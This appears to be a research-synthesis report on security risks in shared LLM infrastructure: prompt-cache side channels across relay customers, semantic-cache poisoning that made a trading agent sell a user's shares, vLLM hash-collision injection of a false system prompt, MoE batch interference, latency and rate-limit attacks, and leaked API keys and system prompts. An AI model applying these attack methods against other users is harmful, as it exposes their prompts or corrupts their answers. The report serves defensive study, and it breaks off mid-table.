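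The researchers play both Alice and Bob. P is a long random text that nobody has sent before, and h is the number of cached tokens when P hits the cache.

| Request | Sender | Text | Cached tokens if customers share a cache | Cached tokens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | P | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob | P | h | 0 |
| 3 | Alice | P | h | h |
| 4 | Bob | A new random text | 0 | 0 |

The result is therefore [0, h, h, 0] for a leak and [0, 0, h, 0] for a valid negative. Bob's first request is the attack, and the other requests are controls. If Alice's repeat also showed no cached tokens, the cache might simply not have stored P, and Bob's miss would prove nothing. If Bob got a hit on a new random text, the count would have come from something other than P, such as instructions the relay adds to every prompt. Sun and colleagues count a result as inconclusive if the cache didn't store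 P or if they couldn't compare the routes the requests took.

A positive result applies only to one route, at one time, and in one direction. Bob may be able to detect Alice's text even if she can't detect his, because a relay can send their requests along different routes.

### Five open-source gateways

Many relays run on open-source gateway software. Sun and colleagues chose six of 29 such projects, examined their code, and ran five of them: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. They gave each gateway two customers and one upstream credential, and connected it to OpenAI and then to Anthropic.

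All ten combinations leaked. Every gateway produced [0, 1408, 1408, 0] with OpenAI and [0, h, h, 0] with Anthropic, where h was between 1,066 and 1,074. A monitoring program between the gateway and the provider recorded the outgoing requests. In the OpenAI tests, it recorded exactly four requests with the same credential and four different answers, so the gateway wasn't replaying a stored answer.

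The researchers chose to put both customers on one credential, and the providers say that customers should share a cache in that case. More importantly, if an operator doesn't set up any separation, none of the five gateways considers the customer when picking a credential, according to their source code. They choose by model, group, provider or route, and spread requests over whatever credentials can serve the model. For example, NewAPI picks at random, and uni-api takes its credentials in turn.

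An operator can configure each of the five gateways to reserve a credential for one customer. Buying more credentials without changing the settings doesn't do this. Three of the gateways choose a credential again for every request, so a customer's prompts gradually reach the caches behind all the credentials.

Some caches also depend on what the customer requests and what the gateway allows. Anthropic stores a prompt sent through its Messages API only if the request asks for caching, so a relay customer who never asks leaves nothing in that cache for Bob to find. Google's Gemini has two kinds of cache. Sun and colleagues found no leak in any valid test of the automatic one. To use the other, a customer creates an entry and refers to it by name. Four gateways rejected a real request to create such an entry. LiteLLM forwarded it, but only after the researchers gave the customer's key explicit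 permission.

### OpenRouter and other live relays

To avoid favoring models that were likely to leak, Sun and colleagues started with OpenRouter's daily lists of the 50 most used models from 26 July to 1 August 2026. Before they knew any results, they selected the 28 closed chat models that met their criteria. They then ran the four-request test using two of their own accounts.

| Result | Models |
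|---|---|
| Leak on at least one route | 12 |
| No leak on the route tested | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
| Not tested with the final version | 4 |

The 12 models with a leak accounted for 33.7% of the tokens processed by the 28 models, and 7.1% of all tokens on OpenRouter. These percentages cover all of the models' traffic, and other customers may have been able to detect only some of it. OpenRouter may serve one model over several routes, and some requests may have used BYOK, avoided caching or been too short to cache. Many results were also inconclusive, so the true number of leaking models is uncertain. But the study shows that the problem Fahey found wasn't limited to three models, and that customers could still detect each other's prompts more than half a year after the report to OpenRouter.

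The attack costs very little. The records of these tests, including discarded and repeated ones, list 156 requests with a total price of $0.66.

Sun and colleagues also repeated Fahey's comparison on one route. Bob detected Alice's text in all five trials with OpenRouter's credentials but in none with BYOK, where Alice's own repeats still all produced hits. This rules out a cache shared by all the provider's customers as the cause of the leak on that route, because separate keys wouldn't have prevented it. Gu and colleagues had found such shared caches at seven providers in 2024.

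The researchers also found independently run relays that used two of the five gateways. Of two NewAPI relays, one leaked, and the second produced a valid negative in one direction and an inconclusive result in the other. Two Sub2API relays leaked in 2 of 9 and 1 of 8 valid trials. Such low rates would be expected if a relay spread its customers over several accounts, but an outsider can't check how it chooses accounts. Two more relays, whose software the researchers couldn't identify, leaked in both directions.

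### Which step loses the customer's identity?

A relay may process a request in several steps, and any of them can remove the information that separates Alice from Bob. Sun and colleagues describe what decides a request's place in the provider's cache as a list of seven values:

I = (c, n, m, ρ, s, p, r)

- c is the identity behind the upstream credential.
- n is the namespace, a value that the provider adds to cache keys.
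- m is the model.
- ρ is the route to the provider.
- s is a value that steers related requests to the same machine.
- p is the part of the relay's credential pool that handles the request.
- r is the name of a cache entry, if the customer created one explicitly.

The list doesn't include the relay customer. Alice's identity affects the cache only if the relay uses it to set one of these values and the provider keeps requests with different values apart. This has to hold for both cache reads and cache writes, since the two can use different values.

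Under this model, a tester can look for the cause of a leak by changing one value, keeping everything else the same and repeating the test. As described earlier, Sun and colleagues compared shared and separate identities at an unnamed provider. They did this as part of a larger test that also changed the namespace, with 15 trials assigned at random.

| Upstream identity | Namespace | Trials in which Bob detected Alice's text |
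|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 5 of 5 |
| Shared | Separate | 0 of 5 |
| Separate | Shared | 0 of 5 |

Either change was enough. If the change made no difference, five hits and five misses would split this perfectly between two groups of five in only 2 of 252 arrangements (p = 0.008). The effect also appeared in two complete gateways, NewAPI and LiteLLM, where giving the two customers separate provider identities changed the result from [0, 1408, 1408, 0] to [0, 0, 1408, 0].

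#### Adapters

An adapter translates a customer's request into a particular provider's format. In one version of Sub2API, the general adapter for OpenAI's format passed on the caller's cache key. Both customers had supplied the same cache key, and the result was [0, 185, 185, 0]. The Grok adapter instead derived a separate value from each customer's relay key, and the result was [0, 0, 184, 0]. A relay can therefore leak for one model but not for another, and an operator who checks only one adapter may wrongly conclude that the whole relay is safe.

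A customer can't always fix this by supplying a unique value. LiteLLM's chat adapter dropped the field altogether, while NewAPI passed it on.

#### Credential pools

A relay with several credentials may choose a different one for each request. Sun and colleagues tested a gateway that picked randomly between two keys. Bob detected Alice's text in all three trials in which both requests used the same key, and in none of the three in which they used different keys. There were only six trials, and the researchers recorded the gateway's choices instead of setting them, but the results match the model's prediction.

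Random selection protects a text that Alice sends once much better than one she sends repeatedly, as it does when requests are spread over several servers. Coding agents send the same opening text with every request, so a pool would do little to hide which agent a customer uses.

#### Nested relays

Suppose Alice and Bob use a relay that gives each of them a separate namespace and forwards their requests to a second relay. If the second relay replaces both namespaces with its own, their requests reach the provider in the same namespace.

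Sun and colleagues built this arrangement and found that Bob could detect Alice's text, but not when the second relay kept the original values. They ran only one test of each kind with a real provider. They repeated each test with five new texts on a simulated provider, which confirmed what the relays forwarded but not how a real cache would respond. An honest relay can therefore handle requests correctly and still expose its customers through a second relay that they may not know exists.

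### More customers than caches

A relay could give every customer a separate upstream account, but providers limit how many accounts it can get. If the relay's customers outnumber the cache domains that the provider enforces, at least two customers must share a domain.

D is small on the services that Sun and colleagues examined. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and a customer who needs a second organisation has to ask the support team to create it, according to OpenAI's *Can I create an additional Platform API organization?* Anthropic's own API separates caches by workspace and allows each organisation at most 100 active workspaces, which share the organisation's rate limits. Extra workspaces don't increase D for Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

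A relay with 1,000 customers and 100 workspaces would do best to put ten customers in each. If N is a multiple of D, the share of all pairs of customers who are in the same domain is then

(N/D − 1) / (N − 1)

With these numbers, the chance of sharing a credential with a particular customer is 9/999, or about 0.9%, compared with 100% if everyone shares one credential. A customer who signs up once would be unlikely to share a workspace with a particular victim, but a determined attacker could open more accounts. If the relay assigned each new account to a workspace at random, about 230 accounts would give a 90% chance of sharing one with the victim. A hit would also reveal more than it would with a single shared credential, because only a few other customers could have caused it.

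OpenRouter reports more than 10 million users. Spread evenly over 100 workspaces, they would still come to 100,000 in each.

The counting argument shows that customers must share domains, but sharing a domain isn't enough for one customer to detect another's prompts. The provider also has to cache the text, both requests have to reach the same cache entry before it expires, and Bob has to see a sign of the hit.

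In August 2026, Sun and colleagues treated OpenAI's `prompt_cache_key` field as a way to influence routing, because OpenAI didn't describe it as a security boundary. By late November, OpenAI was recommending a separate key for each customer as a defence against probing. A relay can create as many of these keys as it likes, so if OpenAI enforces the separation reliably, the number of organisations no longer limits how many customers the relay can keep apart at OpenAI. The relay still has to send the keys, and gateways that ignore the customer's identity would need to be modified to do so.

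Bring-your-own-key (BYOK) avoids the shortage of domains because each customer supplies one. It protects only requests that use the customer's key. If a relay switches to its own credential when the customer's key fails or reaches a rate limit, the request goes into the shared cache.

Some relays can't separate customers by workspace or project. Sub2API, for example, is designed to divide up consumer subscriptions, whose credentials offer neither, so each subscription is a single domain at best. In projects that repackage free LLM access, Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 routes and found code that selects or rotates accounts on 304 of them. This code is meant to combine the accounts' free allowances, which doesn't require keeping each customer on one account.

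### From recognising a text to reading one

All the tests so far start with a text that Bob already has. Sun and colleagues also tried to recover a text that the attacking program didn't have, on a live relay that offered a fast version of Grok 4.

The victim account sent about 960 words that the attacker knew, followed by a secret of eight words. The attacker also knew that each secret word was one of four one-token candidates. At each position, the attacker added each candidate in turn to the text recovered so far and compared the cached-token counts. For the first word, the relay reported 1,126 cached tokens for "genius", "picnic" and "kitchen", and 1,127 for "bone", which was the correct word.

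A difference of one token could also come from the attacker's own earlier requests, which enter the cache too. To rule this out, Sun and colleagues built a "shadow" text that the victim never sent, with the same structure but different random words at the start. They scored each guess by comparing its count with the count for the same guess after the shadow text. "Bone" scored −14 and the wrong guesses scored −15. When they repeated the whole attack without the victim's prompt, every guess scored −15, so the extra token must have come from the victim.

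The attack recovered all eight words without an error. There are 4^8 = 65,536 possible sequences, so the secret contained 16 bits of information. Each position took four checks and three requests for each of the four candidates:

8 × (4 + 3 × 4) = 128 requests

The repeat without the victim took another 128 requests, and the victim sent two, for a total of 258 in about 54 seconds.

Sun and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a relay customer can read part of another customer's prompt through a production service, but their conditions were very favourable. Several obstacles kept them from finding a stable live setting for recovering arbitrary text.

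The attack relies on a count that changes with every token, so rounding the count makes it less effective. In an offline test with 192 positions, an attacker could identify the next word at all of them when the count was exact, at 96 or 97 when it moved in steps of two, and at 16 or 17 when it moved in steps of eight.

**Unstable routes.** Unexpected cache misses stopped the two live runs with eight candidates, although the correct word had stood out at all seven positions tested. On another relay, the known opening produced cache hits in both directions, but the researchers couldn't find a reliable signal for even the first unknown word.

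In ordinary text, an attacker has to guess from many possible words rather than four listed options. Simulated probes on 76 real chatbot conversations recovered a short passage in 18.9% of cases when none of it was known beforehand, and in 64.5% when one token of it was known. For a longer passage, the rates were 11.4% and 51.3%. A template or form that reveals where a private detail begins could greatly help an attacker.

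With a dictionary of 2,048 words instead of four, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests for eight positions. At the pace of the live test, that would take nearly six hours, and the route and the cache entry would have to remain available throughout.

An attacker could use fewer requests than this. About half of them confirm that the signal came from the victim. That confirmation matters more to a researcher than to an attacker, though skipping the checks makes errors more likely. None of these obstacles affects the simpler attack on a known text.

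### The relay operator

The operator of a relay can read and alter every prompt and answer, so they don't need to probe a cache. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 with the official APIs. In the first round, answers to factual and reasoning questions differed from the official model's at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others, although a different model is only one possible cause. Four relays returned tool calls (instructions for the customer's software to run a tool) even though the request had forbidden them. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. The researchers could check the balance at only one of those five, and it charged for the extra tokens. They found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to harmless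 coding and setup requests, but an operator could still attack selectively, and the tests couldn't detect one who kept copies of prompts or misused customers' keys. BYOK offers no protection here, and it requires the customer to hand over a working provider key, which a dishonest operator could steal.

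## Can one customer change or delay what another receives?

A customer can't rewrite another customer's answer directly, as a dishonest relay operator can, but can sometimes change it if the server reuses stored work or lets requests in a batch affect one another. Delaying an answer is easier, because customers with separate caches may still share a queue, a GPU's memory or a rate limit.

### Planting an answer in a semantic cache

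An attacker who can use a semantic cache to learn what other customers have asked may also be able to change the answers they receive. The attacker asks a question that makes the model write a misleading answer, which the cache stores. When another customer asks a similar enough question, the cache returns the misleading answer without calling the model.

The cache treats two questions as the same if their embeddings, k₁ and k₂, satisfy

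sim(k₁, k₂) ≥ τ

Here sim is a similarity score and τ is a threshold, often 0.8. The test compares embeddings, so two texts can pass even if they clearly ask for different things.

*When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple attack. The attacker copies a question that other people are likely to ask, such as which VR headset is best, and adds a request to introduce an obscure brand. The combined text still resembles the original question, with an average similarity of 0.87 in the paper's tests, so the next person who asks about headsets gets the cached advertisement.

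*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CacheAttack, a program designed to plant answers to prompts unrelated to the victim's question. It adds a string of tokens to a malicious prompt and adjusts the string until the prompt's embedding is close to that of the victim's question. The attacker can send prompts and observe answers and delays, but doesn't know the cache's embedding model or threshold. The attacker therefore prepares the prompt on a public embedding model, relying on the two models being similar, and also has to guess what the victim will ask.

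| Cache | Copied question plus a request: victim got the attacker's answer | CacheAttack: victim's question matched the planted entry |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 78–94% | 83–87% |
| AWS | 76–87% | 78–81% |
| Azure | 85–91% | 87–88% |
| Alibaba | 77–93% | Not tested |

The ranges cover different ways of writing the prompt or checking the match, and in every case the attacker has no knowledge of the cache's internals. The two columns measure slightly different things, but they suggest that the elaborate search gains an attacker little over copying the question. The attack can also work when the victim words the question differently. Wu, Wang and colleagues reworded 20 poisoned questions in 20 ways each, and GPTCache still returned the planted answer for 95.7% of the new versions.

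CacheAttack's main results on GPTCache come from a pair of embedding models that favours the attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested four models in every combination. When the attacker's model differed from the cache's, the success rate ranged from 49.8% to 86.9%, and the main experiment used the pair that reached 86.9%. The average over all 12 such combinations is about 64%, which is a better estimate for an attacker who has to pick a model without knowing the cache's.

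Timing also limits both attacks. If somebody has already asked the question honestly, the attacker's version may match that entry, and the cache then returns the honest answer and stores nothing new. Planted entries can also expire quickly. Alibaba's default lifetime is 10 seconds, and Wu, Wang and colleagues used the same setting on AWS and Azure, which have no default. An attacker would have to keep planting the answer, and on a busy service it might reach users only occasionally, though that could still be enough for advertising or misinformation.

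#### When the stored answer is an action

The consequences are worse when an agent acts on the stored answer. Zhang and colleagues built a financial agent that could place share orders and gave it a semantic cache. The attacker sent a prompt that got the agent to produce an order to sell 5,000 shares of "Stock A", which the cache stored. A second user then asked a harmless question about market news. The question matched the attacker's entry, and the agent sold shares from the second user's account.

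This agent carried out a cached order without checking whether it matched the user's request. An agent that cached only explanatory text, or asked for confirmation before trading, wouldn't have made the sale. In a broader test of tool use, the agent chose the right tool in 93.2% of cases without an attack and in 8.7% under attack.

#### Why a stricter threshold doesn't solve it

A conventional secure hash gives completely different results for texts that differ by one letter. A semantic cache needs the opposite, because it saves money only if similar questions match. Zhang and colleagues show that this causes errors even without an attacker. If the cache returns a stored answer for a share h of incoming questions, but the answer is right for only a share c, then

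P(wrong answer | cache hit) ≥ 1 − c/h

For example, if an answer suits 2% of questions and the cache returns it for 3%, at least a third of the people who receive it get a wrong answer. Raising the threshold lowers h, but also makes the cache miss some correct matches. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that their attack's success rate stayed stable until the threshold passed 0.95.

Checking whether the stored answer was a plausible reply to the new question worked better. It caught 81–100% of planted answers, although many of the test questions were factual. An advertisement for an obscure headset is harder to catch because it does answer the question. Giving each user a separate cache stops the attack on other users but removes most of the savings, since one person rarely asks the same thing twice.

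These attacks apply to applications and gateways that share one semantic cache among many users. Cloud companies offer semantic caching to developers, so the victims would be other users of the same application, not everyone on the cloud. Providers' prompt caches aren't vulnerable to them because the model writes a new answer each time.

### The weak hash in vLLM's prefix cache

A hash collision in the prefix cache can let one customer change the answer another receives. vLLM identifies cached blocks of text by their hashes. If an attacker's block and a victim's block contain different text but have the same hash, vLLM may load the attacker's keys and values in place of the victim's. The model then answers as if the victim's prompt had contained the attacker's text.

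Older versions of vLLM calculated the labels with Python's built-in `hash()` function, which is not designed to prevent deliberate collisions. From Python 3.12, the hash of `None`, Python's empty value, became a known constant. This made vLLM's labels predictable, so an attacker could look for a collision on their own computer. The project's advisory on the flaw (CVE-2025-25183), GitHub Advisory Database's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025), estimates that a cache of 50,000 messages would produce an accidental collision about once in a trillion requests, so only deliberate collisions were a concern.

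The attacker had to share a prefix cache with the victim and know a prompt that the victim would use. The attacker's block also had to enter the cache before the victim's, or the server would already hold the correct block. The advisory rates the severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation.

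Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, showed that such an attack was nonetheless cheap. They ran vLLM 0.6.4 with a small open model and a system prompt based on the one published for Grok. They replaced the block containing the date with one that redefined the name of a popular software package, and found the extra tokens needed to give both blocks the same label. The search took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost around $0.05. Requests with the genuine system prompt then used the false instruction.

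A popular system prompt is normally always in the cache, which would keep the attacker's block out. But a prompt that includes the date changes every day, and the new version isn't cached until somebody sends it. Wu, Ying and colleagues point out that an attacker could get their block into the cache first and affect everyone who uses the prompt that day.

vLLM 0.7.2, released in February 2025, fixed the predictable labels by starting the calculation from a value that changes each time vLLM runs. Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that producing a collision would then cost an attacker about $88 million in requests. vLLM later added SHA-256, a secure hash, as an option. Using SHA-256 takes an extra 100–200 nanoseconds per token, or one to two milliseconds for a 10,000-token prompt.

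The original attack therefore doesn't work on an up-to-date vLLM server. Wu, Ying and colleagues also found weak hashes in other serving programs. They report a fix for AIBrix. The developers of LMDeploy and rtp-llm acknowledged the problem, but the researchers report no fix for either program. SGLang's prefix cache wasn't vulnerable to this kind of collision. Commercial providers generally don't publish how they label cached blocks, so the researchers couldn't assess them.

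### When requests in a batch affect each other

The calculation for one request in a batch normally doesn't depend on the other requests, except in some mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Layers in these models contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a router decides which experts process each token.

In a mixture-of-experts model, one customer's requests can affect another's output if each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch. Suppose an expert can take 100 tokens and the attacker's requests fill all 100 places. A victim's token that would have gone to that expert is then processed without it, which may change the victim's answer. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) showed that malicious requests could alter or degrade the output for other requests in the same batch.

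The effect can also reveal a prompt. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), the experts choose tokens, instead of the router choosing experts for each token. When the attacker guesses the victim's text correctly, the two texts can compete equally for an expert's last place, and the way the server breaks the tie affects the attacker's own output. Checking a complete guess takes only two requests. Recovering an unknown prompt takes a number of requests that grows as

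V × M²

where V is the size of the vocabulary and M is the length of the prompt. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and a ten-token prompt, this comes to 3.2 million, before any constant factor. The attacker also needs a local copy of the model, and the number of requests to that copy grows by a further factor of 2^(D × N) for a model with D layers and N experts. With 32 layers of eight experts, that factor would be 2^256. The general method therefore doesn't scale to a model of that size, although checking a guess is much easier.

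Both attacks work only if the model limits its experts' capacity across the whole batch and the attacker's request is in the same batch as the victim's. Many current MoE models avoid the problem by not dropping tokens. DeepSeek stated in its 2024 technical report that DeepSeek-V3 drops none in training or use. The two studies are a good reason to check how a new model handles full experts, but they don't show that today's major services are vulnerable.

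A tampered model can remove the separation between requests. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler et al., 2025) describes a mechanism hidden in a model's structure that let an attacker read or control other users' inputs and outputs in the same batch. An ordinary API customer can't install such a model. The risk is to operators who download a model from an untrustworthy source, and to their customers.

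Küchler and colleagues also developed a way to prove that a model keeps the requests in a batch apart. They applied it to models on Hugging Face and found more than 200 with unintended leakage between requests. The cause was dynamic quantization, which rounds numbers on a scale calculated while the model runs. If the server calculates one scale for the whole batch, one user's data can slightly affect the rounding of another's.

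### Slowing down a shared server

An attacker might expect to delay everyone by asking for extremely long answers. On a modern server this has little effect, because continuous batching lets short requests join and leave while a long one is still running. In the tests for *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, ordinary users' TTFT rose by only about 3–6% even when half to three quarters of the requests were malicious. The paper gives an upper limit for the average delay that one such request adds when the server has enough memory:

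extra TTFT ≤ prefill time / B

Here B is the number of requests the server can run at once. If the attacker's prompt takes 100 milliseconds to prefill and B is 16, the extra delay is at most 6.25 milliseconds, however long the answer is.

One customer can delay another mainly by using up the memory they share. Each running request needs more of this memory for its KV cache as its answer grows. The tests used vLLM 0.11.2, which by default admits requests in order of arrival. If the request at the front of the queue doesn't fit in the remaining memory, all requests behind it wait, even those that would fit. If running requests outgrow the memory, the server interrupts the most recently admitted one, discards its KV cache and recomputes it later.

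The Fill and Squeeze attack keeps the server close to this limit, so ordinary users' requests wait in the queue or lose work in progress. The table shows the average effect on those users when the attacker used plain-language prompts against a server with one 48-gigabyte GPU.

| Model | TTFT normally | TTFT under attack | Time per later token normally | Time per later token under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
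| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 11.05 s | 35 ms | 194 ms |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 97.83 s | 68 ms | 244 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 5.31 s | 38 ms | 90 ms |

The paper's headline range, a 75- to 742-fold increase in time to first token (TTFT), covers only the first two models. The increase for the third was about 68-fold. Each attack cost less than a dollar at the prices the researchers assumed.

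The averages hide large differences between users. On Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% waited at least 400 seconds, which contributes about four seconds to the 11-second average. Most users may have noticed little delay while a few waited several minutes. On Gemma3-12B, the average wait was about 98 seconds, much closer to the 168 seconds for the slowest 1%, so long waits were probably common.

Several settings weaken the attack:

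- A limit on how much cache memory one customer can hold prevents that customer from filling the pool, provided it covers all of the customer's accounts together.
- A scheduler that lets smaller requests pass a blocked one removes most of the increase in TTFT. So does fair queuing, which divides service among customers. Answers may still arrive more slowly once they have started.
- Hard limits on answer length keep requests from accumulating so much cache. The attack had no harmful effect on TTFT with Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers attribute to its stricter length limits.
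- Sending output in larger pieces removes the attacker's timing signal, which makes the attack less efficient but doesn't stop it.

More hardware also helps the defender. When the researchers spread the model over eight GPUs, the same attack no longer worked. But legitimate traffic helps the attacker by filling part of the memory. In tests based on real traffic patterns, the attack cost about 40% less when the server was busy.

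Like vLLM, SGLang is vulnerable to these delays. Fill and Squeeze raised TTFT on SGLang to between 42 and 212 seconds, depending on the model. Simpler attacks that only requested long answers sometimes caused even longer delays, because SGLang reserves memory for each request's expected answer.

For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't attack a public service, but they observed a commercial deployment of a much larger model without trying to slow it down. Their estimates of memory use were 77% accurate with one copy of the model and 68% accurate when requests alternated between two, compared with 87% in the laboratory, so the timing signal exists in at least one production system. Whether an attacker could fill the memory of a large provider, with many servers and limits on each customer, remains untested.

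### Using up a shared rate limit

If all of an application's end users share one upstream credential, a single user can use up the application's rate limit. The provider will then refuse the other users' requests, even if it has plenty of spare capacity.

Suppose the provider lets the airline's chatbot send 1,000 requests a minute, and the chatbot normally sends 300. One visitor runs a script that sends the chatbot 5,000 a minute. If the chatbot forwards requests in order of arrival and the traffic is evenly mixed, about 94% of the requests come from the script. The provider accepts 1,000 a minute, of which about 57 come from the other travellers, so more than 240 of their 300 requests fail.

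The visitor could do the same with fewer, longer requests, because providers also limit tokens. If the allowance is two million input tokens a minute, 20 documents of 100,000 tokens each would use it up. Somebody who connects a coding tool to the chatbot for free computation could cause the same failures without intending any harm.

Creating another key usually doesn't help, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Kimi apply their limits to organisations or projects, not to keys. If the airline's website and phone app use separate keys in one organisation, a flood of requests through the website can stop the phone app too. On OpenAI's platform, the airline could put the two in separate projects and give the website's project a lower limit. That would leave some of the organisation's allowance for the phone app, but the website's users would still compete with one another.

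Relay customers can also use up each other's allowance when the relay uses its own credentials. A relay with several upstream accounts can switch to another when one reaches its limit, but a large enough burst of requests can exhaust them all. A customer who brings a provider key from an account nobody else uses has a separate allowance with the provider, although the relay may impose its own limits.

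To the provider, the flood looks like one customer exceeding an agreed limit. If the flood exceeded only a per-minute limit, service normally recovers soon after it stops. The developer also pays for the visitor's requests, so if they use up a prepaid balance, the application stays offline until the developer adds money.

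## Who pays and who is blamed when a developer's key is misused?

A provider charges each request to the account its API key belongs to, and holds the account's owner responsible for the request's content. A developer can therefore pay for requests that someone else wrote, or lose access because of them. This can happen in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Situation | What the other person has | What the developer can lose | First remedy |
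|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider obtains the key | A working copy of it | Money, stored data, account standing | Revoke the key |
| Somebody exploits the application | The application's interface, but not the key | Money and allowance | Enforce limits on the server |
| A user breaks the provider's rules | An ordinary account with the application | Access for all users | Tell the provider which requests came from which user |

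### How outsiders find keys

A key should stay on the developer's server. If the web page with the airline's chatbot contains the key, every visitor receives a copy.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, looked for such mistakes on about 10 million websites. They searched an archive of page loads from September 2025, including the scripts each page fetched, for text in the format of known credentials. They then checked with the services which credentials still worked, and confirmed 1,748 across 14 services, including 181 OpenAI keys on 256 sites.

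That is about one site in 40,000. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers scanned only landing pages and could miss keys that a page assembles from fragments.

Most of the exposures were in JavaScript, often in files that build tools had made by combining many scripts. The source code may refer to a key only by a variable name, but the build tool can replace that name with the key itself, so a developer who checks the source code sees nothing wrong. Many tools publish only variables whose names start with an agreed prefix, such as `NEXT_PUBLIC_`. One developer told Demir and colleagues that a plugin had overridden this rule and published every private variable. Another had put "PUBLIC" in the name of a key meant for an internal server.

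The researchers emailed the affected organisations and checked the sites and keys every day for two weeks. The number of exposed OpenAI keys they found fell from 153 to 44. But removing a key from a page doesn't disable it, and anyone who copied it can keep using it until the owner revokes it. Across all 14 services, exposures fell by half over the two weeks, while the number of working credentials fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked. Owners may hesitate to revoke a key that several of their programs use, so there is good reason to give each program its own.

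Of the 53 recipients who acknowledged the warning, 39 hadn't known about the exposure. One who had known said they had scrambled the key so scanning tools wouldn't flag it.

Android apps have the same problem, because anyone can download an app and read its code. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for ways to use an app's language model without the app. The program scanned 2,950 apps and wrote working attack scripts for 120 of them, or 4%. Of these scripts, 65 used credentials written into the app's code, and 13 used keys captured while the app was running. Most of the others repeatedly obtained free-trial tokens.

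The 4% is a low estimate, because the program often failed to find the screen where users talk to the model. When the researchers found that screen by hand in 40 apps, the program broke into 18 more.

Some developers had followed bad instructions. All 22 keyboard apps that used the Tappa toolkit contained a usable key, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that developers often copied Tappa's sample code, which had the key in it. Two other apps exposed Anthropic keys. Anthropic offered no Android toolkit, and in its Java instructions it told developers to write the key into their code. That can be safe on a server, but strangers can take an app apart and find the key.

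Many of the developers the researchers contacted didn't reply or considered the problem insignificant, though 16 apps improved their security. One developer overlooked the warning for several months and replied only after an attack had cost them money.

Some developers also put credentials in system prompts. For *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues tried to extract the system prompts of 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms. They counted an extraction as successful if the developer confirmed it, or if at least seven of ten attempts gave consistent text and two researchers agreed. By that standard, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked their prompts, although about half of those prompts included instructions to keep them secret.

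About 17 of the applications that leaked (1.6%) revealed access secrets, a category that includes API keys, private addresses of internal services and system identifiers. One travel planner's prompt contained a key for the mapping service Amap. The developer's model key doesn't need to be in the prompt because the server sends it separately, so the bill from such a leak would more likely come from a mapping or search company than from the model provider.

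All six platforms acknowledged the reports, and Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem as medium severity. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a secret in a prompt can also end up in conversation histories, logs, memory stores and error messages. Deleting the key from the prompt is therefore not enough, and the owner has to replace it.

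### What a stolen key opens

The provider's rate limits cap how fast a thief can spend the developer's money. For input tokens, the most that a thief can spend in a day is

price per token × tokens allowed per minute × 1,440 minutes

If the airline is allowed to send two million input tokens a minute at $8 per million, the thief can spend up to $23,040 a day on input, plus the cost of the answers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an estimate from the security company Sysdig that stolen model access could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. A spending cap or a small prepaid balance stops the loss sooner, but reaching the limit also takes the application offline.

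The key may also give access to files, queued batches or conversation threads in its workspace or project, depending on the provider and the key's permissions. If the application that summarises contracts keeps its customers' uploads there, a thief may be able to download them, which could do far more harm than the bill.

Anthropic lets a platform register a profile for each of its customers. The example in Anthropic's *Create User Profile* uses an ordinary API key, and the same interface has calls for listing and reading profiles. Someone who stole such a key could probably use these calls to list the platform's customers, including any names and countries the platform had supplied.

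A stolen key also puts the thief in the same cache domain as the developer's users, even if the owner carefully controls who joins the organisation. The thief can send any prompt and read the cached-token count to test whether one of the application's users recently uploaded a certain document. If the developer labels requests to keep users' caches apart, the thief has to know or guess the right label.

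Dividing an account into projects or workspaces limits some of this damage. Suppose a company runs a public chatbot and a contract summariser, and the chatbot's key leaks. If each product has its own OpenAI project, the thief can't use that key to open the summariser's files. But OpenAI's prompt cache covers the whole organisation, so the thief might still be able to detect the summariser's documents. On Anthropic's own API, both files and cached prompts stay within a workspace. This protection is weaker if the stolen credential works in more than one workspace, as some do.

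Separate keys also make theft easier to notice. If the whole company uses one key, a thief's requests are hard to pick out of the total usage. A developer whose chatbot has its own key can compare the provider's usage figures for that key with the chatbot's records.

There is little evidence on how much data exposed model keys give access to in practice. Demir and colleagues measured access only for GitHub tokens. The 119 working tokens gave access to 9,720 code repositories, but one token accounted for 3,496 of them and some gave access to none. A developer of radio transmitter firmware first told the researchers that a token could only read public code, then checked and found that it had full access. Owners of model keys could easily misjudge their keys' access in the same way.

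### Why limits in the app don't work

An attacker can exploit an application's paid access without seeing the key. An app might allow five free questions a day, limit each question to 500 characters and show only the first part of a long answer. If the app enforces these limits rather than the developer's server, an attacker can record one of the app's requests to the server, change the text and send it again from a script. The script skips the app's checks, so the server answers and the developer pays.

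Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by hand on 181 Android apps and got around at least one restriction in 127 of them (70%). The table shows the restrictions that affect cost.

| Restriction | Apps that had it | Apps where the researchers got around it |
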